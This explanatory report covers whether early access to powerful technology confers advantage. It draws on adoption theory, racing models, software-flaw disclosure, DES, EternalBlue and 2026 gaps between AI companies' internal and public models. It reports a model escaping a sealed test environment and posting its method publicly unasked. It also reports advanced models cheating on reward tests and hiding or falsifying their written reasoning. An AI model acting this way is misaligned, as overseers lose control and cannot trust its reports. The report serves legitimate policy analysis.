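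This kind of power lasts only while nobody else offers a good substitute. Bell could keep other firms' telephones off its network because there was no other network to join. A customer refused by one AI company can usually go to another whose model is nearly as good, so a single company's choices matter less than they would if it were far ahead. But Konwinski notes that training a leading model costs billions of dollars, so few companies offer one, and several with similar policies could shut out the same people.

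### The case that adoption matters more

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that nations gain power by using new technologies widely and that being first matters much less. He disputes a common account in which a country dominates a new industry, collects monopoly profits for a while and uses them to overtake its rivals. Ding says this account leaves out technologies such as electricity and computing, which are useful in almost every industry. Their benefits arrive slowly because each industry has to find uses for them and train people. The country that benefits most is therefore the one with the most ordinary engineers who can adapt the technology, even if another country has the best inventors.

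Ding tested this on three industrial revolutions. Before the First World War, Germany led in the new chemical industry, but the United States became the leading economy by spreading machine tools and standardised parts through its factories, helped by widespread training in mechanical engineering. In the 1980s many people expected Japan to overtake the United States because of its strength in consumer electronics and computer chips. It did not, which Ding attributes to American firms and universities spreading the use of computers more widely.

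The Bell settlement fits his argument too, since most of the gains came from small and new firms outside telecommunications.

Ding's account relies on only three cases, and each has other possible explanations. Japan's property and stock market crash, for instance, did a lot of damage unrelated to computers. The account also describes economic strength that takes decades to build, so it hardly applies to a surprise attack or a coup. And it assumes that people need skills to use the technology. If AI systems supplied those skills, the shortage of engineers that slowed earlier technologies might matter much less.

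The political scientist Michael Horowitz argued in *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010) that an armed force benefits from a new military technology only if it can afford it and reorganise around it. The Royal Navy had the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck in 1918, but used carriers mainly to support its battleships. The American and Japanese navies made carriers the centre of their fleets and fought the decisive carrier battles of the Second World War.

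But his argument also implies that if a technology demands a lot of money and reorganisation, few rivals can follow, and a first mover that does reorganise can stay ahead for a long time. A small, young organisation may find it easier to change than an old navy. AI companies can rebuild their research around their models within months, while a ministry of defence may take years to change how it buys software.

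The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that AI will affect society slowly, however fast its capabilities improve. They distinguish between inventing a method, building products with it, people first using those products, and changing how work is done to benefit from them. Each step takes time. Factories gained little from electric motors until their owners redesigned the buildings and the work, decades after the first power stations.

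They expect the delays to be longest where mistakes are dangerous, as in medicine. They also doubt that AI will ever be much better than trained people at forecasting political events or persuading people to act against their own interests. If they are right, two of the capabilities that Davidson and colleagues fear may never give anyone much advantage over trained people.

OpenAI's figures give Narayanan and Kapoor some support. Its agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing code for the software that runs its models, and OpenAI says humans are still central to its research. But its researchers are adopting the tools very fast, and the median researcher's use rose 62% in a single month. An AI company can adopt its own model without persuading hospitals, courts or schools to change. The delays that Narayanan and Kapoor describe therefore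 limit what a company can do to the rest of society much more than they limit its research.

### When existing elites take over or block an innovation

All of this assumes that the holder is free to use the technology, but people who already have power may take it away. Frieden and Silve (2022), in *The political reception of innovations*, modelled a society in which an established elite owns the existing capital and controls taxes and regulation, while a separate group, the innovators, holds the new technology first.

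In the model, an innovation appears unexpectedly, the elite tries to control it, others copy it if they can, and the elite then sets taxes. The elite can take over the innovation and restrict competition, let others develop it and tax the profits, encourage it with low taxes, or block it with taxes so high that nobody uses it. An elite that could tax away all the gains would never block a useful innovation. The elite blocks innovations because it cannot capture all the gains and its own assets lose value.

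The most important question is whether an innovation threatens those assets. Landowners had a reason to welcome railways and mechanical reapers, which raised the value of farmland, and to resist factories, which drew workers away from the land and pushed up wages. The effect is larger when an innovation touches many industries. The model also includes whether an innovation is easy to copy, tied to a place, easy to hide or expensive to start. Frieden and Silve point out that gold in the Democratic Republic of Congo is easier to hide than bulky coltan, a metal ore, and therefore harder for whoever controls the area to profit from.

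An AI company is vulnerable to seizure and theft. Its data centres cost billions, stay in one place and are hard to hide, so a government could tax them or take them over. A trained model is a file, which a thief can copy and hide. Early possession might then give power to the state that seizes the company rather than to the people who built the technology, as partly happened with the physicists who built the atomic bomb.

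The model assumes that the elite sets the rules throughout, but a coup would change who sets them. It also assumes that the elite knows about the innovation before it has to act. If power can build up unseen, as Stix and colleagues fear, the elite's chance to act may come too late.

### When each side would be right

The disagreement is partly about which kind of power is meant. Ding has the better evidence on how nations gain wealth and military strength over decades. A lead of 6 or 12 months makes little difference to a change that takes 30 years, and other countries will have the technology long before the change is complete. People who fear early possession are thinking of actions that take days or months, such as breaking into a rival's computers, and a short lead can be long enough for those.

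A lead must last longer when the holder needs more people to make use of it. Selling a product to hospitals means waiting for thousands of doctors to change how they work, and during that time competitors catch up and governments pass laws. Trading on advance knowledge takes one person and some money. Coups have always fallen in between because they need soldiers, and the worry is that AI would reduce the number needed. If AI systems remain unreliable and need close human supervision, plotters will still need many helpers, and Horowitz's point about reorganising will apply to them as it does to navies.

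A company's lead depends on its rivals' speed as much as its own. If several AI companies accelerate together, none gains much advantage over the others, although all of them may widen their lead over governments and the public. METR examined only Anthropic, so its assessment cannot show whether Anthropic is accelerating faster than its rivals or they are all accelerating together. Comparable measurements at OpenAI and Google would help if they included unreleased models, which account for part of the speed-up at Anthropic.

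## When does delaying public access make people safer?

Delaying public access to a technology can give those who already have it power over other people, but it can also give those people time to prepare. Whether they benefit depends on who can use the technology during the delay and what they do with it. Some of the best evidence comes from software security, where companies, researchers and spies have kept dangerous knowledge to themselves for periods ranging from a few weeks to many years.

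### Discoveries that would be ruinous if everyone had them

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most balls so far have been white (beneficial) or grey (mixed or somewhat harmful). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He thinks humanity has avoided one by luck, and notes that people cannot put a ball back once they have drawn it.

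His main example is an imaginary history in which nuclear bombs are easy to make. The physicist Leo Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933. In the imaginary version, he finds that anyone can set one off with a piece of glass, some metal and a battery. He wants other physicists to stop publishing on the subject, but they ask why, and telling them would spread the secret. A government ban on nuclear physics would lead every excluded student to guess at the reason. In reality, only nine states have nuclear bombs, in large part because uranium and plutonium are scarce.

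Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, some set of capabilities will make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". In that condition, states cannot reliably stop every individual from committing a terrible crime, and nothing reliably makes states cooperate when their vital interests are at stake. People's motives also vary so much that a few would cause mass destruction even if they would suffer greatly for it. Devastation means an event at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global output lasting over a decade. Bostrom argues that it would be unreasonable to be confident that the hypothesis is false, but he does not claim that it is true.

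Delay could help even if every possible technology arrives eventually, because the order of arrival matters. Bostrom wants protective technologies to come before the destructive ones they protect against, or as soon as possible afterwards. In *Differential Technology Development*, Sandberg gives the example of vaccines. Nothing obvious prevented people from inventing them before long sea voyages began, and if they had, the New World might have escaped its massive epidemics.

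A dangerous technology may be hard to use at first. Bostrom imagines several years in which only specialists in a particular kind of laboratory can use it. Screening the staff of those laboratories would reduce the danger during that period, and governments could prepare for when anyone can use the technology.

Bostrom sees delay as only a partial answer, because some dangers may never have a good defence. His general remedy is far stronger policing and global governance. He describes a world where everybody wears a camera and microphone around the neck and AI systems check the recordings for suspicious behaviour. Whoever ran such a system would have enormous power, so people who worry about early monopoly have a strong reason to see how much a temporary delay can achieve first.

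### Why big spenders meet new dangers first

A delay is easier to arrange if the first people to encounter a danger are few and easy to find. Pilz and colleagues expect this to be true of most dangerous AI capabilities. They describe two effects of cheaper training. A given capability spreads to more developers (the access effect), but each developer can also train a better model for the same money (the performance effect), so the biggest spenders stay ahead.

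Suppose it takes $100 million of computing to train a model with some dangerous skill, and the cost of matching it falls tenfold every two years, roughly the rate Mosaic claimed for GPT-3. A developer with $10 million will be able to train such a model after two years, and one with $1 million after four. By then $100 million buys what would have cost $10 billion at the start, so the leader should have a much stronger model to use in defence. That model could, for example, find and repair software flaws before weaker models find them.

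Pilz and colleagues describe several ways this could fail. Some skills have a ceiling. Programs that read handwritten digits have been more than 99% accurate since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget no longer helps much. If a dangerous skill has a ceiling, followers will catch up, and the leader's only advantage will be that it can run more copies. In biology, an attacker with a weaker model might still beat a defender with a better one.

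The companies that spend the most will not always be the first to develop a dangerous capability. AlphaFold, an AI system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computing that GPT-3 did. A similarly specialised tool could help someone design a biological weapon, and a small laboratory could build one before any large company does.

### What society can do in the meantime

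*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) discusses how to reduce the harm from an AI capability without changing who has it. The paper compares this with adapting to climate change, which happens alongside efforts to cut emissions. It traces harm through a chain in which someone develops a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, the use succeeds, and wider damage follows.

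One of their examples is a criminal who uses AI to write convincing emails to a company's staff, hoping to get into its computers and sell what is there. There are three points at which the company can act:

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt harder or less attractive. The company can hide its employees' contact details, and the state can punish offenders.
- **Defence** makes the attempt less likely to succeed. The company can train its staff to spot false emails and let very few of them open sensitive files.
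- **Remedy** limits the damage after a successful attempt. The company can keep some false documents on its servers, so that a buyer cannot trust what the thief is selling.

Bernardi and colleagues describe adaptation as a repeating cycle of identifying a risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and measuring whether it worked. They recommend staged release, in which a company gradually makes a model available to more people, because early information gives people more time to complete the cycle. For instance, the American defence research agency DARPA began funding work to protect infrastructure before AI tools that find software flaws had spread widely.

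Bernardi and colleagues offer the framework as a way to think up measures and make no claims about which would work. They also give a reason to doubt that a delay of a few months is enough. Governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood, even though the causes of lung cancer are much easier to trace than those of most harms from AI.

### Racing can use up the lead

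The case for delay assumes that whoever holds the technology uses its lead to be careful, which may not happen if it has a rival. Bostrom imagines that Manhattan Project scientists had calculated a 1% chance that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere, and that they needed ten more years to settle the question. They would have wanted to wait but feared that Hitler might not wait.

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple mathematical model of this problem. Several teams race to build the first powerful AI. Each team has some level of capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete precautions). A team's score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins.

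If the winner's safety is s, its project succeeds with probability s and otherwise ends in disaster. A team gets 1 if its own project succeeds, 1 − e if a rival's succeeds, and 0 in a disaster, where e measures the enmity between teams. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

When teams know one another's capabilities, a leader that is ahead by d chooses a safety level of d/e, up to a maximum of 1. For example, if e is 0.5 and the lead is 0.2, the leader chooses 0.4.

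- If the rival lets the leader win, there is a 40% chance of a success worth 0.5 to the rival. It can expect 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2.
- To win instead, the rival has to make up the gap of 0.2 by cutting its own safety to just under 0.2. It would then have almost a 20% chance of a success worth 1, so it would again expect about 0.2.

The rival gains nothing by overtaking, so it stays where it is. If the leader had chosen a safety level of 0.6, the rival could have won with a level just under 0.4. The rival would have expected a payoff of almost 0.4 from winning, compared with 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 from losing, so it would have overtaken. Going below 0.4 would only add risk for the leader. In general, the rival's two options are equal when s − d = s(1 − e), which gives s = d/e.

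A lead of 0.2 therefore leaves a 60% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.4 leaves 20%. At 0.5 or more, the leader can take complete precautions. Lower enmity has the same effect as a longer lead, since halving enmity doubles the level of safety the leader can maintain. Publishing the leader's methods, or letting someone steal them, would shorten the lead and make disaster more likely.

### Why more information can raise the risk

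Armstrong and colleagues also compared what happens when teams know more or less about capabilities. They assumed each team's capability falls at random between 0 and a number μ. When μ is large, capability decides the race and teams gain little by cutting corners. The percentages below are calculated from their formulas for two teams.

| Setting | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows everything |
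| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), high enmity (e = 1) | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Skill matters a lot (μ = 2), moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Skill matters little (μ = 0.5), moderate enmity (e = 0.5) | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Disaster is least likely when no team knows any team's capability, including its own. Cutting precautions then only slightly improves a team's chance of winning but definitely adds risk. Once capabilities are public, a leader with a close rival knows that it has to cut corners to stay ahead. Public knowledge is generally more dangerous than private knowledge, but the last row is an exception. When skill matters little, every team has low capability, and teams that know only their own low capability take large risks.

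The danger in the model comes from what rivals know, which seems to be a reason not to tell the world how advanced a secret project is. But a company can tell a government or an inspector without telling its competitors. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy can make it harder for teams to build the trust an agreement would need.

In the model, a winner that avoids disaster counts as a success whatever it does next, even if it seizes power, so the model can't be used to judge whether a long lead is good for everyone else. It also assumes a fixed amount of safety work that each team can do or skip, and leaves out the possibility that a leader spends its extra months making its next system faster.

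### Software flaws and the deadline

Software companies and the researchers who find flaws in their products have a well-tested way of handling delay, called coordinated disclosure. The researcher first tells only the software's maker, who prepares a repair, and then publishes the details once the repair is ready or a deadline has passed.

Delaying publication of a software flaw protects users because criminals would otherwise learn of it before anybody could fix it. A deadline for publication also protects them, since the maker may prefer to save money by leaving the flaw unfixed and hope that nobody else notices. The CERT Coordination Center, an American body that handles reports of flaws, normally publishes after 45 days. Google's Project Zero, which looks for flaws in widely used software, gives makers 90 days. If they fix the flaw in time, it usually waits another 30 days so that users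 can install the repair.

Somebody else is unlikely to find the same flaw during a short delay. Even at 20% a year, the highest rediscovery rate considered earlier, the chance of this happening within 90 days is about 5%.

In 2025 Project Zero began announcing, about a week after reporting each flaw, which product was affected and when the deadline would fall, while withholding the technical details. This ends the disclosure lag early without giving attackers the method. But the product's name hints at where to look, so the announcement probably carries some risk.

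### A cipher that a secret made stronger

In the 1970s IBM designed a cipher that became the Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the US government adopted in 1976 and banks used for decades. DES scrambles data partly by looking up values in eight fixed tables, and IBM would not fully explain how it had chosen them. The NSA had reviewed the cipher, and many outsiders suspected that it had planted a hidden weakness.

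In 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a new way to break ciphers, called differential cryptanalysis. The attacker has the system encrypt many pairs of messages that differ in a chosen way, and studies how the encrypted versions differ. If some differences appear more often than they would by chance, they reveal parts of the key. The attack worked well on several ciphers but badly on DES, where it needed about 140 trillion chosen messages.

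Don Coppersmith, one of IBM's designers, explained why in 1994. His team had known of the attack by 1974 and had chosen the tables to resist it. They kept quiet after discussions with the NSA, because publishing their reasons for the design would have revealed a technique that worked against many other ciphers and would have deprived the United States of an advantage over other countries.

The secrecy protected people who used DES but not people who used other ciphers. DES users didn't need to know about the attack because the defence was already built in. The Japanese telephone company NTT published the FEAL cipher in 1987, and Biham and Shamir broke it with thousands of chosen messages, compared with trillions for DES. If FEAL's designers had known about differential cryptanalysis, they could have built a stronger cipher.

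Because of the secrecy, outsiders also could not confirm or rule out a hidden weakness for almost twenty years. The real weakness was the short 56-bit key, which outsiders could see from the start and which Diffie and Hellman complained about at the time. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, built a machine for under $250,000 that found a DES key in less than three days by trying possible keys one after another.

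### EternalBlue

EternalBlue was an NSA exploit for a flaw in how Windows computers share files. It let an attacker take over a machine without its owner clicking on anything. The Washington Post reported that the agency used it for more than five years and that some officials worried about what would happen if it got out.

A group calling itself the Shadow Brokers began publishing stolen NSA tools in August 2016. On 14 March 2017, reportedly after a warning from the NSA, Microsoft released a patch for the flaw that one of the tools, EternalBlue, exploited. The Shadow Brokers published EternalBlue on 14 April. On 12 May a program called WannaCry began using it to spread between computers, locking files and demanding payment. It hit more than 200,000 machines in about 150 countries. In England it disrupted about a third of the National Health Service's hospital trusts, which had to cancel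 thousands of appointments. The American and British governments blamed North Korea.

In June another program, NotPetya, used the same flaw in an attack on Ukraine that spread to companies around the world. American officials estimated the damage at $10 billion.

Users had 59 days between the patch and WannaCry, and many did not install it in time. If the NSA had told Microsoft about the flaw five years earlier, far fewer computers would have been vulnerable by 2017. The attackers might have found another flaw, but flaws that let malware spread without any action by the user are rare. The agency gained intelligence in those years, but outsiders cannot judge its value, so EternalBlue alone cannot prove that keeping flaws secret is always wrong. Still, the people harmed by the leak had no say in the decision and got no obvious benefit from the delay.

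### How the US government decides

The United States has a formal procedure for such decisions, the Vulnerabilities Equities Process. An early version dates from about 2010, and the White House published a fuller charter in November 2017, after WannaCry. Under the charter:

- An agency that learns of a flaw unknown to the public reports it to a secretariat at the NSA, which has one business day to notify the other agencies.
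- Agencies with an interest have five business days to agree or object to the recommendation to disclose the flaw or keep it.
- If they disagree, their experts try to settle the matter. A review board from about ten departments and agencies then decides, by majority vote if necessary.
- If the decision is to disclose, the government aims to tell the maker within seven business days. If it is to keep the flaw, the board looks at it again each year.

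The board has to consider how widely people use the product, how much harm an attacker could do, how likely others are to find the flaw, and whether the maker could repair it. It also considers how useful the flaw is for spying, police work or war, and what would happen to relations with companies and allies if the secret came out.

An important exception is that an agency that buys a tool may have agreed not to disclose how it works. In 2016 the FBI paid for a way into an iPhone used by an attacker in San Bernardino, California. It then said it could not put the flaw through the process because it had not bought the technical details.

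The public figures are hard to interpret. The NSA said in 2015 that it had disclosed more than 91% of the flaws that went through its internal review, but it did not say how long it had used them first. The first public report on the process, covering the 2023 fiscal year, put the number of disclosed flaws at 39, including ten that the board had kept secret in earlier years. The report did not give the number of flaws still secret, which would show how much risk the government is taking on everyone's behalf.

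### The case for openness

The physicist Arthur Kantrowitz argued in a 1989 essay, *The Weapon of Openness*, that openness makes a democracy stronger. He accepted that secrecy can protect an advantage for a short time, but thought it harmed the country that relied on it over a longer period, because secret programmes escape criticism and their mistakes last longer.

The history of cryptography partly supports his view. GCHQ had a working public-key method but wasn't sure it was secure, and outsiders could have tested it. In 1993 the US government proposed the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secretly designed cipher but give the police a built-in way to listen. The following year Matt Blaze tested a prototype and found that users could disable the police's access, a serious problem that the designers had missed. But DES shows that good insiders can sometimes get a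 secret design right.

Kantrowitz was writing mainly about which country would be stronger, though, and a technology that improves quickly in the open may also become dangerous quickly. Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask a narrower question: when does publishing research help defenders more than attackers? How much it helps either side depends on whether that side would have got the knowledge anyway and whether it can use it. Publication helps attackers most when they have the skill to apply a discovery but not to make it. For defenders, it also matters how many people will work on a solution, whether one exists, and how hard it is to spread.

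| Published knowledge | What defenders can do with it | How they can spread the defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A flaw in a program | Write a repair, often within weeks | Automatic updates |
| How to make a dangerous virus | Look for a vaccine, which may not be possible (HIV still has none) | Vaccination, if there is a vaccine |
| How to copy a building's master key from an ordinary key | Replace the lock system | By hand, building by building |
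| How to build a uranium centrifuge | Almost nothing, since it does not help anyone build a better bunker | There is nothing to spread |
| How to fake a person's voice with AI | Teach people not to trust a familiar voice | By changing a habit that everyone relies on |

Blaze published the master-key method in 2003. He came from computer security, where publishing was normal, and locksmiths called him irresponsible. Shevlane and Dafoe think AI researchers made a similar mistake by applying the rules of computer security to a technology that mostly exploits human habits.

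The main example is GPT-2, a text-generating model that OpenAI announced in February 2019 and released in stages because it feared misuse. Two master's students at Brown University built their own version before the staged release was over, to show that anyone determined enough could do it. One of them complained that software researchers often wait only about a month before publishing a flaw. But repairing a program removes the flaw, and no similar repair can stop people from believing a convincing fake.

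Detecting fakes is not an easy solution. A team at the University of Washington built Grover, a model that writes false news articles, partly to help people recognise them. When the team used its own detector to remove the articles it could identify, the rest were harder to catch. An attacker with the same detector could filter articles in the same way.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research would harm security more than help it in a significant fraction of cases. Their conclusion covers only misuse, and they list other benefits of openness, including letting outsiders see what laboratories are doing. They also reject the excuse that someone else will publish soon anyway, and suggest that researchers ask which rule they would want the whole field to follow.

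AI that finds software flaws is hard to place in the table. Defenders can repair the flaws it finds, so public access should eventually favour them. But a repair takes weeks to write and install, while attackers can use a flaw as soon as they find it. Giving everyone such a tool on the same day would probably favour attackers at first, which is a good reason for a short delay but not for a long one.

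### What a delay needs in order to help

A delay is most useful when there is a defence to prepare. If there is none, the delay only postpones the harm, though people may still value the extra years. Governments can also use the time to make attacks harder to carry out, as they did with uranium and plutonium.

Defenders need access to the technology, or at least to the knowledge that lets them prepare. Sandberg gives the early example of the Mohists, a Chinese school of thinkers in the Warring States period, who developed defensive methods of warfare and taught them to cities under attack so that aggression would no longer be worthwhile. Restricted release can also help defenders when the chosen users maintain software that many people rely on, as in Anthropic's Project Glasswing. It helps much less when the company chooses users because they pay well. Each additional defender given access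 also makes a leak more likely.

A delay makes people safer only if somebody uses the time to prepare. Clymer, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development*, warn of "adaptation lag", in which safety measures and government fall behind fast-changing capabilities. They say most safety practices take more than two years to prepare. They also consider that AI systems might reach catastrophic capabilities within about a year by improving themselves, though they call their accounts of how this might happen speculative. On those figures, a delay that starts when the dangerous capability appears would be too short, and preparation would have to begin at least a year earlier. This is one reason they want companies to tell their governments quickly about catastrophic risks, including risks from models that only the company uses.

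The secret also has to be kept for as long as the plan requires. Sandberg reviewed attempts to ban or control technologies and found that none was completely effective. Control worked best when a technology needed large, visible and expensive facilities, when few people wanted it, or when one authority could make and enforce the decision. It failed when people could develop the technology cheaply and secretly. People can copy a leading AI model without the large facilities needed to train it.

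An organization can lose a secret tool just by using it. In 2019 the security company Symantec reported that a hacking group, which others have linked to China, had used versions of NSA tools at least a year before the Shadow Brokers published them. Symantec thought the group might have copied the tools after seeing the NSA use them in an attack. Losing an AI system this way could be worse than losing an exploit. Clymer and colleagues expect that a stolen system might go on improving itself, and the theft would be harder to remedy because nobody can recall every copy of a model the way a software maker can repair the flaw behind an exploit.

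Finally, the holder should not be the only one who decides when the delay ends. A holder under commercial or military pressure can find a reason to extend the delay, or to end it early because a rival is close. Project Zero's deadline works because it runs out whether or not the software's maker is ready. The US government has no such deadline for the software flaws it keeps secret, and the annual review leaves the decision with agencies that may want to keep using them.

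## How far ahead of the public are AI companies, and who gets access first?

In 2026, AI companies put some new models on sale within two weeks of announcing them and kept others for their own use for months. Outsiders cannot measure the full lead, because companies rarely say when a model first worked. Most known intervals are counted from the announcement, so they show only the minimum time a company had the model to itself.

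### GPT-2 and GPT-4

OpenAI released GPT-2 in stages over about nine months in 2019, starting with a 124-million-parameter version in February, followed by larger ones in May and August and the full 1.5-billion-parameter model in November. Mint's *How dangerous is Mythos, Anthropic's new AI model?* reports that Dario Amodei, then OpenAI's research director and now the head of Anthropic, insisted that the world needed time to prepare. The main fear was that people would use GPT-2 to mass-produce misinformation. Understanding AI's *Why Anthropic believes its latest model is too dangerous to release* says this fear was overblown.

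OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it on 14 March 2023, after about six months of testing and adjustment. During testing, more than 50 outside experts looked for dangerous behaviour, and companies such as Duolingo and Stripe built products with the model before OpenAI announced it. Microsoft put GPT-4 into its Bing search engine in February 2023 but confirmed this only on the day of OpenAI's launch, so some members of the public used the model for about five weeks without knowing it.

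### The dates for 2026

Claude Mythos Preview is the best-documented case. Anthropic announced it on 7 April and said it was too good at finding and exploiting software flaws for general release. In one test, researchers asked the model to break out of a sealed computer environment and message a colleague. Understanding AI reports that the model did so, then posted details of its method on public websites without being asked.

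Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public on 9 June. According to AI Safety Newsletter's *AISN #75*, Anthropic described its capabilities as similar to Mythos Preview's. Fable 5 had strict limits on biology and hacking, and Anthropic also made a version without them, Mythos 5. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* quotes Amodei's later remark that Anthropic held Mythos back from February to June. So the company had the capability for about four months before the public could use a limited version, and it announced Mythos roughly halfway through.

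OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was released sooner after outsiders learned of it. Reuters reported on 7 August that OpenAI could not rule out "critical" hacking ability in the model. OpenAI began giving selected organisations access on 3 September and planned to include paying subscribers within days.

| Model | Company had it by | Announced or reported | First outside users | Public access |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
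| Claude Mythos Preview | February | 7 April | About 50 organisations | 9 June, as the limited Fable 5, which went offline within days |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Unknown | Late June | About 20 customers | OpenAI expected it within weeks |
| Anthropic's "Model 2" | Mid-August | 14 August | None known | Not planned |
| GPT-6 Astra | Early August | 7 August | Selected organisations | September, for paying users |
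| OpenAI's mathematics model | Early September | Early September | None known | None by 24 November |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | Late September | Late September | None known | Halted on 28 September |
| Gemini 4 Argon | Unknown | 30 September | Selected cybersecurity partners | Mid-October, for paying users |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | Unknown | 28 October | Selected cybersecurity partners | 9 November, for paying users |
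| Claude version behind the Riemann proof | October | 20 November | None known | None by 24 November |

In the table, the wait for Mythos is counted from when Anthropic had the model, while the waits for the Gemini models are counted from when Google announced them. Google's engineers were already using Argon for their own work when it went on sale, so the true wait for it was longer than two weeks.

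Several of the models have no release date, so an average based only on released models would make the typical wait look too short. Ablon and Bogart faced the same problem with flaws that were still secret.

Based on METR's dates, Anthropic may have used the oldest of the unreleased models behind its research speed-up for three months or more before METR reported.

### Models that companies may never sell

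Anthropic said in an August risk report that it did not plan to release an internal model it calls "Model 2". Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) says the model is apparently more powerful than Mythos and that the company was not slowing its AI development broadly.

Mills (2026) reports in *AI employees sound alarm* (Axios, 24 November) that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believe their companies can safely release their strongest internal models. Staff are debating whether to deploy such models only internally, and some want to stop training new ones.

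Mills's sources have two main technical worries. First, companies train models partly by rewarding them for passing tests, and more capable models get better at earning the reward by cheating. Second, companies have relied on reading the reasoning that a model writes down before it acts, but the sources say the most advanced internal models sometimes hide this reasoning or write a misleading version of it.

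The article relies on more than two dozen unnamed people, some of whom work outside the two companies. It gives no test results and doesn't specify which models the staff fear or what share of employees agree. People who are alarmed may be more willing to talk to a reporter than people who aren't. The article is reasonable evidence that a serious dispute exists, but outsiders can't use it to judge who is right.

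Neither company's reply amounts to a denial. An OpenAI spokesperson said the company had adopted safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe" and that the company might hold back even when this cost it money.

Six days later Anthropic paused the general release of new advanced models. Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety* reports that the company also moved the start of training for its next model from November to January. Entrepreneur's *Anthropic CEO Says the Company Is Holding Back New AI Models* reports that it postponed the launches because its safeguards against misuse are not yet strong enough. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a newly trained model to research future ones.

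Tech Trenches, a critical blog, points out that no one outside Anthropic can check the pause, because the company alone knew the original start date for training and it will decide when the safeguards are good enough. The blog also notes that Anthropic's October share prospectus told investors about a delay of more than a month, and that the company released Fable 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. Still, the blog believes that Anthropic delayed something, because a false statement in a prospectus can bring legal penalties.

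A company can also make money from a model without letting anyone use it directly, much as the Chamberlens did with their forceps. Mills reports that some people want the strongest models to stay inside the top companies, which would sell products for business, science and mathematics instead. Customers would get some of the benefit, but they couldn't study the models, adapt them or find out what else they could do.

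### Google's faster releases

Google's releases do not fit the pattern of ever longer waits. It announced Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September for selected cybersecurity partners only, and Business Today's *Gemini 4 Argon is built for longer work tasks* reported that there was no public release date. Two weeks later paying customers worldwide could use it, though Digital Trends' *Gemini 4 Argon is finally available for developers, businesses, and paid users* reported that free users still could not.

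Google repeated the process with a stronger model, Gemini 4 Carbon. Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026) reports that cybersecurity partners got the model first, on 28 October. Subscribers to Google's most expensive plan and paying developers got it 12 days later, on the day Anthropic released Fable 5.2. Hindustan Times' *Google Gemini 4 Carbon is now available, but only for top-tier subscribers* reports that Carbon then led a general index of AI ability with a score of 59, against 58 for Claude Opus 5.5 and 57 for GPT-6 Astra.

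Google put the next model, Neon, straight on sale. The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model* counts it as the fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks. Google held back only a cybersecurity version, which was due to go to approved defenders.

So a company with one of the strongest models on sale can still release quickly. But Google had reasons to hurry. CNA's *Google launches flagship AI model Gemini 4 Argon for developers, businesses* says Google was trying to regain ground after months of delays, the departure of several leaders of its Gemini team and the cancellation of Gemini 3.5 Pro. Google says its researchers and models work "hand in hand", which suggests that it uses its models to develop new ones. It hasn't said whether it is using a better model than Carbon internally.

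### The Riemann proof and the share sale

In 1859 Bernhard Riemann made a conjecture, now called the Riemann hypothesis, about how prime numbers are spread out. A formula estimates how many primes there are below any number. For the first trillion numbers it gives about 37.6 billion and is wrong by 38,262. The Riemann hypothesis, if true, guarantees that the error stays small however far one counts. The Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million for a proof.

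According to Freedom Bunker's *Did Claude Just Solve Math's Most Famous Problem?* (2026), Anthropic had announced in August that an unreleased version of Claude had improved a partial result on the problem. OpenAI was also using an unreleased model for mathematics, and in September it announced a result on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. Hours earlier, according to Computational Complexity (2026), Tristan Buckmaster had posted related work done with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. In October, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts written by its model.

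Alpöge went on to the Riemann hypothesis, and his account gives unusually exact dates:

- **6 October:** the first step in the timeline of the proof that he says Claude compiled.
- **15 November, a Sunday:** the argument came together late at night. He wrote to Amodei with a question that began "Hypothetically, if I were to have", and eventually asked whether he could announce it.
- **16 November:** the last step in the timeline, a more general version of the hypothesis.
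- **19 November:** Anthropic's shares began trading, after a sale that raised $81 billion.
- **20 November:** Alpöge published a four-page note and the proof itself, written as computer code.

Alpöge, Amodei and probably a few others therefore knew about the proof while investors were deciding what to pay for the company. That knowledge was commercially valuable mainly for what the proof suggested about Claude, rather than about prime numbers. Alpöge credited the model with the crucial steps and wrote that near the end it "far outpaced me".

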